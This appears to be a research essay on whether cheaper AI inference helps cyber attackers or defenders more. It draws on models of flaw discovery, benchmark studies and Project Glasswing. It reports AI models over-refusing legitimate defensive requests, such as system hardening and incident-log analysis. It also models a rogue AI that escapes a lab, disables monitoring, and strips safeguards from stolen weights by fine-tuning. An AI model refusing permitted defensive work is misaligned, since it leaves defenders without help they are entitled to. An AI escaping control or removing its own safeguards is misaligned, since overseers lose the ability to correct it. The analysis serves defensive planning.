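In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Withers (2025) asks whether stronger AI systems reliably find every flaw that weaker ones find. If they do, a rogue AI running an older or smaller model would have little to gain from searching software that a better model has already checked. If they don't, it could still find flaws that the better model missed, just as human researchers often find flaws that other researchers missed. Another copy of the rogue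 AI's model is the system most likely to search exactly as the rogue AI does, but it is also the system defenders have least reason to trust.

The assumption that nobody writes new flaws favours the defender. Cheaper inference also makes it cheaper to write software, which will contain new flaws. If a tenfold gain also produces ten times as much code with the same density of flaws, N rises from 1,000 to 10,000, the defender still finds only a tenth of the flaws, and the attacker ends up with 90 zero-days instead of 0. Under this assumption, the defender never catches up, and the number of zero-days grows in proportion to the gain.

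Newer models track flaws over time, as they appear and as defenders repair them. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) studies the defences of AI systems. It proves that a finite attack surface will eventually be secure, with probability 1, if every remaining weakness has a lasting chance of being discovered, repairs work, and later updates do not undo them. For surfaces that keep growing, the paper distinguishes between eventual protection against each particular attack and complete protection at any one time. Defenders might eventually repair every weakness and still always have some left to repair, because new ones keep appearing.

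*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models software flaws as a queue in which each flaw waits until somebody repairs or exploits it. In the model, AI speeds up the arrival, repair and exploitation of flaws by the same factor. If everything happened ten times faster, the queue would not grow, but ten times as many attacks would succeed each month. Yun and colleagues find that successful attacks can increase by an even larger factor than the speedup.

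*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) adds a population of attackers that grows around each flaw until the flaw is repaired. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the attackers' growth rate is lower than both the defenders' discovery rate and their spare repair capacity. In one example, AI improves both sides by the same factor, and the defence still collapses because discovery falls behind, even though repair keeps up.

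This can happen because the attackers' growth is the rate at which they arrive minus the rate at which they leave. Suppose attackers arrive at a rate of 2 a week and leave at a rate of 1.5, for net growth of 0.5, while defenders discover flaws at a rate of 1. If AI doubles the rates of arrival and discovery but attackers leave no faster, the attackers' net growth rises to 2.5 and overtakes the discovery rate, which rises only to 2.

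Unequal gains could also favour the attacker. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), most stages of a cyberattack used to need skilled people, and AI could remove that bottleneck. If the attacker in the original example gained fiftyfold while the defender gained fivefold, both would find 500 flaws and the attacker would have 250 zero-days. A defender who reached saturation by finding and repairing all 1,000 flaws, however, would be safe from an attacker of any size.

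### Flaws found but not repaired

In the original model, a flaw stops being useful to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. In practice the defender still has to repair it. The following variant, which is new here and not part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis, assumes that defenders repair only a fraction r of the flaws they find:

expected usable flaws = min(N, A) × (N − r × min(N, D)) / N

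Some of these are not strictly zero-days, because the defender knows about them, but they are just as useful to an intruder. The starting numbers are the same as before.

| Gain on both sides | All finds repaired | Nine tenths repaired | One tenth repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| Twofold | 16 | 16.4 | 19.6 |
| Fivefold | 25 | 27.5 | 47.5 |
| Ninefold | 9 | 17.1 | 81.9 |
| Tenfold | 0 | 10 | 90 |
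| Hundredfold | 0 | 100 | 900 |

If defenders repair only a tenth of the flaws they find, a tenfold gain for both sides leaves the attacker with 90 usable flaws instead of the 0 that full repair would give. In the column for nine tenths, the attacker's number of usable flaws rises, falls and then rises again as the gains grow. The second rise occurs because the defender has run out of flaws to find, while the attacker is still discovering the hundred that nobody has repaired. For any repair fraction below one, further equal gains eventually favour the attacker again, until it too has found every flaw.

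A fixed repair capacity has a similar effect. If defenders can repair only 100 flaws in the period, however many they find, the attacker's total rises steadily from 9 to 90 as both sides gain tenfold. Cheaper inference helps defenders only if it speeds up repair as well as discovery. The record of Project Glasswing gives some evidence of whether it does.

The variant may even be too favorable to defenders, because it assumes that the attacker must find each flaw itself. Once a developer publishes a repair, anyone can study it to find the flaw and then attack machines that haven't installed it. Withers notes that this used to take attackers days or weeks. Cosandal and colleagues cite a reported 2026 campaign against newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents, first got its own code running on a victim's machine in under four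 hours, and compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries. In the table's tenfold case with one tenth repaired, 900 flaws remain unrepaired. If repairs for them were public but not installed, the attacker could use all 900, not just the 90 it would have found itself.

### Who finds a flaw first

Garfinkel and Dafoe set aside first-strike advantage, the benefit of moving before the other side does. They follow a suggestion by the political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann to treat it separately from how effective each side's investments are. Their model counts the flaws each side has found over some period, regardless of order. If the attacker finds a flaw on the third day and the defender finds it on the thirtieth, the model counts no zero-day, although the attacker had 27 days to use it. The zero at the bottom of the first table therefore means that the attacker has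 no secret flaws left at the end, though it may have had some earlier.

A participant in a forum discussion about AI and cybersecurity showed how much this matters with an informal simulation, in which attackers and defenders searched the squares of a grid for a fixed number of weaknesses. On a very large grid, multiplying both budgets helped the attacker, because the defender hardly ever checked the same squares. On a very small grid, the participant reasoned, bigger budgets should make no difference, because both sides would find everything anyway and only who got there first would matter. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the defender wins outright in that situation. The participant warned that the simulation was simple, largely unchecked and possibly buggy. The reasoning about the small grid is still sound, because equal gains don't change which side is ahead when both can search the whole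 surface.

That is a serious gap in the model when the threat is a takeover, because a rogue AI that gets into a developer's computers during those 27 days may be able to copy itself elsewhere or disable the monitoring. The defender won't undo that by finding the flaw on the thirtieth day.

### Paying to search everything

Withers argues that AI could end up favouring attackers because of its running costs. Older security software needs little computation, so a defender can run it everywhere at almost no extra cost. The most capable AI models are expensive to run, and they do better the longer they run. Defenders may therefore be unable to afford frontier AI across their whole attack surface, while an attacker can afford to use it on one part. The cost of defence would then start to rise with the amount of software to be checked, as it does when human experts do the checking.

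The model can express this by dividing each side's budget by the price of finding a flaw. Suppose a flaw costs $10,000 to find, the defender has $1 million and the attacker has $100,000. These budgets buy 100 and 10 finds, as in the first row of the first table. Searching everything would cost $10 million, which the defender doesn't have. If the price falls to $1,000, the defender's $1 million is enough. Within this model, then, a large enough fall in price answers the CNAS argument, and Withers himself estimates that the price of a fixed level of capability falls tenfold or more each year. A smaller fall makes matters worse. At $2,000 a flaw, both sides can search five times as much, and the attacker has 25 zero-days.

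This answer assumes a fixed number of flaws, and Withers doubts that there is one in any practical sense. He calls the supply of flaws in complex software "effectively inexhaustible", at least as people write software now, and expects more powerful tools to keep finding more. The newest models also stay expensive. Suppose last year's model has become cheap enough to find all 1,000 flaws within its reach, and then a new model can find another 1,000 at the old price. The attacker is back to 9 zero-days, and the rise and fall starts again. Although defenders would be exposed to the new model, their safety from last year's would still help a good deal against a rogue AI that can only run an old model.

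The model also treats everyone who wants the software repaired as a single defender with one budget. Suppose instead that the 1,000 flaws are split evenly among ten programs, and that all the defensive effort goes to one program with a rich owner. The attacker can choose any of the other nine, where nobody is repairing the flaws, and keep every flaw it finds, 10 at first and 100 after a tenfold gain. After the same gain, the defensive effort would be enough to find all 1,000 flaws if it were spread across the ten programs. Cheaper inference makes the neglected programs cheaper to protect, but someone still has to decide to protect them.

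People who follow the field closely disagree about how soon saturation might come. The security expert Bruce Schneier, whom Garfinkel and Dafoe cite, has suggested that continued progress will make it feasible to find and fix every flaw in a given piece of software. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, an essay that follows up a study of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, describes a move from sparse to dense searching. People used to examine only a little of the world's code because skilled labour was scarce, but AI can examine much more. The essay predicts that this will eventually favour defenders, but that 2026 and 2027 will be difficult because repairs reach users slowly.

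## Attack and investigation tested at the same cost

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a unit of effort finds one flaw for either side. Real attackers and defenders do different work, so a dollar of inference may be worth more to one than to the other. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) measured this by giving the same AI agents both kinds of work and recording what each attempt cost.

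### One price for two jobs

The attacking half of the study uses Cybench, a set of 39 challenges from hacking competitions. An agent might have to break a weak cipher or get into a web application to find a hidden string of text, called a flag. It works in an isolated environment with a command line and Python, and has three tries at submitting the correct flag.

The defending half uses Boss of the SOC (BOTS) v1, a contest published by Splunk, which makes software for searching computer logs. A SOC, or security operations centre, is a team that watches an organisation's systems for intrusions. The logs record two incidents at a fictional company, a defaced website and a ransomware infection. The agent answers 31 questions about them, worth a total of 10,300 points. It can search the logs freely and make a few outside lookups, such as who registered a web domain. Each wrong answer reveals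 a hint, which reduces the points for a later correct answer.

Every model tried each task three times, for a total of 117 attack runs and 93 investigation runs. Most runs had a $2.10 spending cap that the agent didn't know about, and a run that went over its cap counted as a failure. The recorded costs include the model and the paid lookups, but not Splunk's servers or the time an analyst would need to check the answers.

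Comparing scores at different spending caps gives a rough forecast of what cheaper inference would do. If prices fell by a factor of 2.6, $0.80 would buy what $2.10 buys now. DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, showed the clearest contrast between attack and investigation. It solved 76.1% of the attack challenges with a cap of $0.80 and 86.4% with a cap of $2.10. On investigation, it earned 73.0% of the points at $2.10 and 73.9% at $4.20. If this pattern were general, cheaper inference would help attackers but barely help the people investigating them.

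Kassianik and colleagues think investigation depends mainly on disciplined tool use, which means knowing which logs to search and when an outside lookup is worth its price. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 93.9%, and made 603 tool calls in total, while DeepSeek v4 Flash made 4,450 at the lower cap and 4,938 at the higher one. Once an agent has overlooked the crucial field in the logs, extra money often pays for more searches in the wrong place.

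### How flat the investigation curve is

The two DeepSeek comparisons used different methods. For attack, the researchers took one set of finished runs and worked out which would have failed under an 80-cent cap. For investigation, they ran a separate set at each of two caps. The second set cost less in total than the first ($39.29 against $43.50) although its cap was twice as high, so the cap did not limit most of the runs. Eight runs at the lower cap and 14 at the higher one ended because they reached a limit of 250 messages. The 95% interval for the change in score when the cap doubled runs from a loss of 4.9 points to a gain of 6.9.

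The researchers also made a better comparison by applying the 80-cent cap to finished runs of both kinds. The last two columns here, newly calculated from those results, give the share of the missing points that the larger budget recovered.

| Model | Attack score, $0.80 to $2.10 | Investigation score, $0.80 to $2.10 | Missing points recovered, attack | Missing points recovered, investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
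| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% to 74.4% | 91.3% to 93.9% | 42% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% to 94.0% | 74.1% to 81.0% | 30% | 27% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% to 86.4% | 73.0% to 73.0% | 43% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 gained more points from extra money on investigation than on attack. Opus 4.8 did the opposite, but it started only 8.7 points short of a perfect score on investigation. As a share of the points left to gain, the difference between attack and investigation is modest for Opus and almost disappears for GPT-5.5. The limit on scores therefore explains a good part of the flat curve for the strongest models, but not DeepSeek's result, since DeepSeek missed more than a quarter of the points at every budget.

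Leaked answers may also flatten the curve. BOTS v1 has been public since 2017, and a model can give an answer it memorized in training at almost no cost. Kassianik and colleagues tested for this by asking the models the questions without giving them the logs. GPT-5.5 earned 54.9% of the points, Opus 4.8 earned 50.0%, and Claude Fable 5 earned 14.6%. Some of these points could have come from good guessing. The researchers didn't run the test on the DeepSeek models or on Cybench, which is also public.

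*More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), offers another explanation that fits DeepSeek well: extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit, and helps little when feedback is weak. A Cybench flag has a recognisable format, so an agent knows when it has found one. An investigator who has picked the wrong file name gets no such signal before submitting it. Analysts in real investigations have the same problem, because nobody tells them when their reconstruction of events is complete.

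Investigation is only one part of defence, and it starts after the intruder has got in. Other defensive jobs give better feedback. An engineer who repairs a flaw can rerun the attack to see whether it still works, so repair may benefit from cheaper inference in much the same way as attack does.

Attackers may gain more from budgets above these caps. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, success rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled, and agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after their budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average, more than twice the highest cap in the study by Kassianik and colleagues.

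Neither half of that study closely resembles a live network. The attacker faces a challenge designed to be solvable, and nobody is watching. The investigator already knows that an attack took place, whereas a real security team spends much of its time deciding whether anything has happened. For 23 of the 31 questions, the prompt also gives the investigator answers to earlier questions.

### Models that refuse to attack

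The largest difference between the attack and investigation halves came from refusals, not budgets. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attack runs before using any tools. Refusals affected only 5 of its 93 investigation runs, and it earned 88.4% of the points on that half. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 attack runs and no investigation runs. Cheaper inference doesn't help an attacker whose model refuses to do the work, so safeguards like these favour defenders however much inference costs.

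But an attacker needs only one capable model that doesn't refuse. DeepSeek v4 Flash never refused and solved more than four fifths of the challenges. Models that refused may still have the skill to attack. After the researchers' account passed an OpenAI verification check, Sol's attack score rose from 9.4% to 87.2%. Its investigation score fell from 91.4% to 78.8% over the same period, so something besides the safeguards may also have changed.

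A rogue AI running its own copy could avoid many of these restrictions. Anthropic says Fable 5's cyber safeguards include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block dangerous requests. Anyone running a stolen copy could leave the classifiers out. The model might still be reluctant to help because of its training, but *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker who controls a model's parameters can remove this reluctance with a small amount of further training. A rogue AI that bought inference from a commercial provider would face the same safeguards as other customers. Safeguards therefore limit a rogue AI most when it has money but no chips of its own.

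Safeguards on commercial models sometimes block defenders. When Hugging Face investigated an intrusion in July 2026, it first sent the attacker's logs to commercial models. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked these requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The company then switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the blocked models as Claude Opus and Fable, which had very few refusals on BOTS. The attacker wasn't blocked in this way, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the intrusion mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards.

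BOTS probably understates this burden because it consists largely of searching logs. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests that student teams made to AI models while defending live systems in a national competition. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, including 43.8% of those for help with hardening a system (closing off ways in) and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about log analysis. They refused requests that mentioned the user's authorisation more often than others (21.8% against 11.6%), perhaps because attackers often make the same claim.

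These models dated from 2024, and providers have since created ways for defenders to identify themselves. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels of access since October 2026. The lowest covers incident response and malware analysis, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications for it within two days. Permission to use its models for authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems takes two weeks or more. Defenders who apply in advance lose little, but a company that discovers an intruder before applying could lose two days, while a rogue AI with its own copy of a model doesn't have to apply.

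### Attackers and defenders on the same machines

A contest between live opponents avoids comparing two unrelated tests. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, staged 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform for hacking practice. Two teams received identical vulnerable Linux machines and had 15 minutes to defend their own and break into the other. Each team ran one attacking agent and one defending agent at the same time, all using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had full control of its machine, while the attacking agent started with only its target's network address.

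Defence had a higher success rate than attack only when damage to the defenders' own services was ignored. Of the 46 teams, 25 (54.3%) repaired at least one flaw, while 13 (28.3%) broke into the opponent's machine. But defenders often damaged their own services, for example by changing remote-login settings unrelated to the flaw, and only 11 teams (23.9%) repaired a flaw and kept everything running. Seven of those (15.2% of all teams) also kept the intruder out, though some may have faced an attacker who found nothing.

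The difference between 28.3% and either of the stricter defence figures isn't statistically significant. Balassone and colleagues take this as evidence against the widespread view that AI favours attackers, but that reading is too generous to the defence. The 95% interval for the gap between breaking in and complete defence runs from 3.6 percentage points in the defenders' favour to 29.7 in the attackers', so a large attacking advantage remains possible. A standard calculation suggests that reliably distinguishing 28% from 15% would take about 150 independent results for each role, not 46. The attackers might also have done better with more than 15 minutes, which is a short time for an attack with several stages.

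The contest provides even less evidence about who benefits from cheaper inference, because nobody varied the budgets. The cost records are only weak evidence. They are complete for ten of the eleven matches that had a winner, and in those ten the team that spent more won five and lost five. Eight of the eleven winners won by keeping their own services running better than the opponent did, not by capturing a flag.

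Defenders did much better in newer experiments by some of the same researchers. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, let Claude Opus 4.6 attack simulated company networks for an hour at a time. On a network of 30 machines with no defender, it captured 20 of the 30 flags. A single defending agent with control of all the machines reduced this to zero, at a cost of $1.31. A defender on only one machine made little difference, because the attacker used the same flaw on a neighbouring machine instead.

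A smaller model, alias2-mini, captured no flags as an attacker, but as a defender of these networks it prevented as many captures as Opus 4.6 did. This suggests that securing a familiar network takes less ability than breaking into it, and that a cheap model may be enough for defense. The result didn't hold in a more complicated company network. There, alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus but then locked itself out, and the attacker gained control of 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

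The defenders also had big advantages. They knew the network's layout and had its passwords, and in the more complicated exercises they started 30 minutes early. On the 30-machine network, they won by setting firewalls to reject so many connections that every server became unreachable. The score did not measure whether the company could still do business. Under the stricter standard of the 2025 contest, this defense would have failed.

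Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that equal access to better models will keep such contests balanced, because the defender will gain as much as the attacker. This is the symmetry argument again, and their experiments don't test it. The attacker in the defended exercises was always Opus 4.6, so they never matched a stronger attacker with a stronger defender.

### What a fair test would measure

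A fair test would put both sides on the same network and raise their budgets together. The attacker might have $1 and the defender $10 in the first round, then $10 and $100, then $100 and $1,000. If equal gains cancel, the attacker should succeed equally often in all three rounds. If its success rate rises throughout, cheaper inference helps attackers over that range. A rise followed by a fall would suggest that defenders had reached saturation. Kassianik and colleagues varied the budget, but without live opponents. Balassone and colleagues used live opponents but didn't vary the budget.

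The test would need to report break-ins and service interruptions separately, because the verdict can depend on how much each one matters. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) compares automated defenders with a defender that does nothing. Against one type of attacker, doing nothing was better unless the damage from attacks counted for about 30% more than the researchers had assumed. Against another, an automated defender was still better than doing nothing when the damage counted for 30% less. A hospital might reasonably refuse a defence that keeps shutting down its network, but most people would accept several days of outage when faced with an attempted takeover.

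The results should include time as well as money, because real defenders, unlike the agents in these contests, usually have to wait for approval before they change a live machine. The test should also use a new, unpublished network so that neither side has seen the answers in training. The attacker should run without safeguards, as a rogue AI with its own copy of the model would, and the defender should run with the restrictions its provider applies in practice.

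AISI and Irregular suggest measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is better than a plain success rate for comparing attackers because it includes what they spend on failures. For a rogue AI on stolen hardware, the equivalent is hours of chip time per success, since it doesn't pay market prices and can't buy more chip time. At AISI's average of about $10 for a long attempt, inference for a test with 150 attempts would cost the attacking side only about $1,500.

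## Who reaches a new capability first as computing gets cheaper

Defenders and rogue AI usually don't get a new capability at the same time. If defenders get it first, they can find and repair weaknesses before an adversary can use it. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) modelled how falling costs affect the order in which people reach a capability, and concluded that the largest developers will usually reach it first.

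### Two effects of cheaper computing

The model is about the cost of training. A developer invests i dollars, which buy f_h(i) computing operations at current hardware prices. The function f_a describes how well current algorithms turn those operations into performance, p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Hardware and algorithms both improve over time, which has two effects. The **access effect** is that a fixed level of performance costs less over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The **performance effect** is that a fixed investment buys a better model over time.

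Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three actors and a "Capability X", which a model gains when its performance passes some threshold. X might be the ability to break into well-defended networks. A large investor spends heavily to advance the frontier, a secondary actor such as a smaller AI company spends a moderate amount, and an individual spends very little. At first nobody can train a model with Capability X. As costs fall, the large investor trains one first, followed by the secondary actor and then the individual. By then the large investor has a much better model, perhaps with a dangerous Capability Y that nobody else has.

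If this is right, dangerous capabilities will mostly appear first at a few large developers, who can use them to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit those flaws. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is an attempt to do this.

The paper doesn't estimate how long the lead lasts, but its model implies a simple formula. If the cost of reaching Capability X falls by a factor of c each year and budgets stay constant, then

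lead in years = log(larger budget / smaller budget) / log(c)

GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. That is a fall of about threefold a year. At that rate, an actor with a hundredth of the leader's budget reaches the same capability 4.2 years after the leader. If costs fell tenfold a year, it would get there after two years. Both actors get the same gain and the ratio of their budgets stays at a hundred to one, but the lead is less than half as long. This counts against the argument that cheaper AI helps both sides equally, since some of the defenders' preparations take a fixed amount of time.

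Real leads differ from this estimate. Leading developers have raised their spending faster than others and now keep their best algorithms secret, which lengthens their lead. But followers can learn from the leaders, which shortens it. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 148 on a general capability index less than six months after GPT-5 scored 150. Moonshot used about an eleventh of the training computation, based on a speculative estimate for GPT-5. If costs fell threefold a year, the formula would have predicted a lag of more than two years.

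### From training to inference

Cheaper inference also has both effects. Gundlach and colleagues measured an access effect, the falling price of a given benchmark score. The performance effect is that a fixed budget pays for more copies of a model or longer reasoning. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek $0.28, so someone who waited the five months could make about 45 attempts for the price of one with Opus.

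The order in which actors reach a capability through training doesn't carry over so easily to inference. Somebody must pay the full cost of training a model before the first copy can run, which keeps small actors out. Inference has no such upfront cost, so an individual can buy a dollar's worth of the best model on sale, subject to the seller's safeguards, or download an open-weight model and run it without them. A rogue AI doesn't have to pay for training either, because it is already a trained model. Who reaches a capability first through inference therefore depends less on budgets than on which models developers sell, which they publish and how well they secure the rest.

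### Ways to lose the lead

Followers catch up when a capability has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so the richest developer can barely improve while poorer ones approach the same score. Pilz and colleagues point out that the leader can still run more copies of its model, or faster ones. That advantage could be enough to defend software, if defenders can reach the ceiling, but perhaps not to defend against biological threats. Even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

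Publishing a model's weights (its parameters) ends the lead immediately. The individual in the example gets Capability X the same day the secondary actor publishes it, without waiting for training costs to fall. Someone who steals the weights also gets the capability immediately, and in either case nobody can recall the copies.

Developers of open-weight models therefore control part of everyone else's lead time. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. Moonshot cut hacking data before it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model still matched one of Anthropic's strongest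 models from June on three simulated networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

Open weights help defenders too, especially those who can't access the best closed models. Clem Delangue, the chief of Hugging Face, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

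Being first can also bring advantages that outlast a technical lead. Customers build their work around the leader's products, and early profits pay for more chips. In zero-sum contests such as automated trading, a slightly better model can take most of the gains. Pilz and colleagues describe these winner-takes-all effects among companies, but the same effects could equally favour a rogue AI if it were ahead at the right moment. Because of these effects, a developer that stops to test a new model may also lose the market to one that doesn't. Pilz and colleagues note that leaders could lose some of their advantage if they put safety before capability.

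The most serious exception is a rogue AI that begins inside a leading laboratory. The developer who first has a dangerous capability usually doesn't want to misuse it, so some time passes before someone who does can get it. But a rogue AI may itself be the first system with the capability, which leaves no such delay. People outside the laboratory may even face the rogue AI before they have access to the same capability, because developers run new models internally before selling them. OpenAI's research model in the Hugging Face intrusion was one of these internal models.

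The developer could match such a system only with models it might not be able to trust, and Pilz and colleagues note that models that are hard to control would also be hard to use for defence. A developer could recognise the problem and refuse to deploy the model, but falling training costs would eventually let someone else build a similar one.

This advantage probably fades after an escape. Laboratories keep training better models, while the rogue AI would need a lot of hardware to train a successor. If it didn't improve, it would soon fall well behind the frontier, and defenders would regain their lead. But defenders would have no lead in the first months, when the rogue AI could do things that no other system could.

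### How far behind the followers are

Defenders have a lead over a rogue AI that runs on a published model or escaped some time ago. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated the length of that lead by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, 2026. It was still the best open-weight model on December 3, 93 days after a closed model first reached its score. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026.

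These figures may understate the lead, because developers can tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones.

Most estimates of the lag in hacking are somewhat longer than Raschka's. In July 2026, AISI put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June, matched the best models of February on 70 short tasks. On a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model from the previous November. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability to be similar to that of a February model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a lag of six to seven months for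 its successor, GLM-5.3. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a June model, which implies a lag of about five months, and AISI concluded that the gap had stayed about the same since July.

A lead in hacking overall doesn't guarantee a lead in every hacking task. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, and Axios reports that it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. Defenders using those two closed models therefore had no measurable lead at that task.

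Months are also an imperfect measure of the advantage. When models improve quickly, a model that is five months newer may be much better than the older one, which helps defenders who are watching for an attack or fighting one off. But the larger gap in quality doesn't give anyone more than five months to install repairs.

Consumer hardware lags further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the frontier had been 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag was probably somewhat longer, since developers of small models often optimise them for particular benchmarks. The estimate is more than a year old, and the largest open-weight models need far more memory. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter, while Epoch AI's example card, NVIDIA's RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes.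 But once a model with a given capability fits on such a card, guarding data centres no longer prevents anyone from using that capability.

### A lead of months against a repair lag

AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. Whether that is enough time depends on the repair lag, the time between finding a weakness and installing the fix where it is needed.

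Suppose a new model can find a certain set of flaws. Defenders get the model on day 0 and find the flaws at a steady rate over S days. Each repair takes r days, and an adversary gets an equally good model on day L. The share of flaws that defenders have repaired by then is

(L − r) / S

but never less than 0 or more than 100%. A lead of 150 days is close to the current estimates for hacking, and 60 days is close to Kimi K3.1 Pro's general lag at release. For the shortest repair lag, Firefox provides a real figure. The Decoder reports that one fix was public 18 days before the version of the browser that contained it. The true lag was longer, since somebody had to write the fix first and users had to install it afterwards. The other repair lags are invented. They might belong to a company that updates its systems every three months and a hospital that waits nine months for the maker of its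 equipment.

| Lead and search time | 18-day repair | 90-day repair | 270-day repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150-day lead, 150-day search | 88% | 40% | 0% |
| 150-day lead, 15-day search | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 60-day lead, 150-day search | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| 60-day lead, 15-day search | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If cheaper inference makes the search ten times faster and the lead stays at 150 days, the share of flaws the company has repaired rises from 40% to 100%. If the lead also shrinks to 60 days, the share falls to zero, and the company is worse off than before the search sped up. The hospital has repaired nothing in any of the four cases. Even with the longer lead, its first repairs come 120 days after the adversary arrives. If a new generation of models exposed a new set of flaws every four months, the hospital would always be vulnerable.

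Non-technical obstacles can delay repairs. Pilz and colleagues note that AI defenders may need legal permission to work on sensitive networks, and any time they spend waiting for it leaves less of their lead for repairs.

Even an 18-day lag is dangerous if attackers can study the fix during that time, because defenders' lead in finding flaws doesn't protect users who haven't received the fix. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and the model built working attacks from eight of them. The Decoder reports that the first took less than an hour. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could also attack six Firefox releases using fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users, for roughly $1,000 each.

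Finding flaws faster also creates more work for the people who fix them. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of disclosures of critical flaws in October 2026 that strained the specialists who respond to them. He thinks the strain looks like a sign that the system is working, with more people and money going into repairs, but he expects the number of newly reported flaws to keep rising for a long time.

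## Project Glasswing: finding flaws early and repairing them late

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company did not plan to sell it to the public and instead gave it to defenders, in the clearest real trial so far of giving them a lead over attackers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and repair flaws in their own systems and in open-source software (programs whose code anyone can read and reuse) before attackers had a model as good.

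Project Glasswing is also a trial of nearly free inference. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the price of searching for flaws did not hold the partners back. It also donated $4 million to organisations that support open-source software, and only this money could be used to pay people.

The partners had this class of model to themselves for about two months. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that on June 9 Anthropic announced a wider release of a related model, Claude Fable 5, which has safeguards against misuse. The partners' lead over an adversary who can avoid such safeguards was longer, but at most about seven months, because Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model that matched one of Anthropic's June models on simulated networks, came out on November 4.

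### From suspected flaw to patch

A flaw remains usable after it is found, until somebody has confirmed it, told the software's maintainers, written a patch and installed it on the machines that need it. The May 22 update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the two most serious grades. Several partners were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000, including 400 serious ones.

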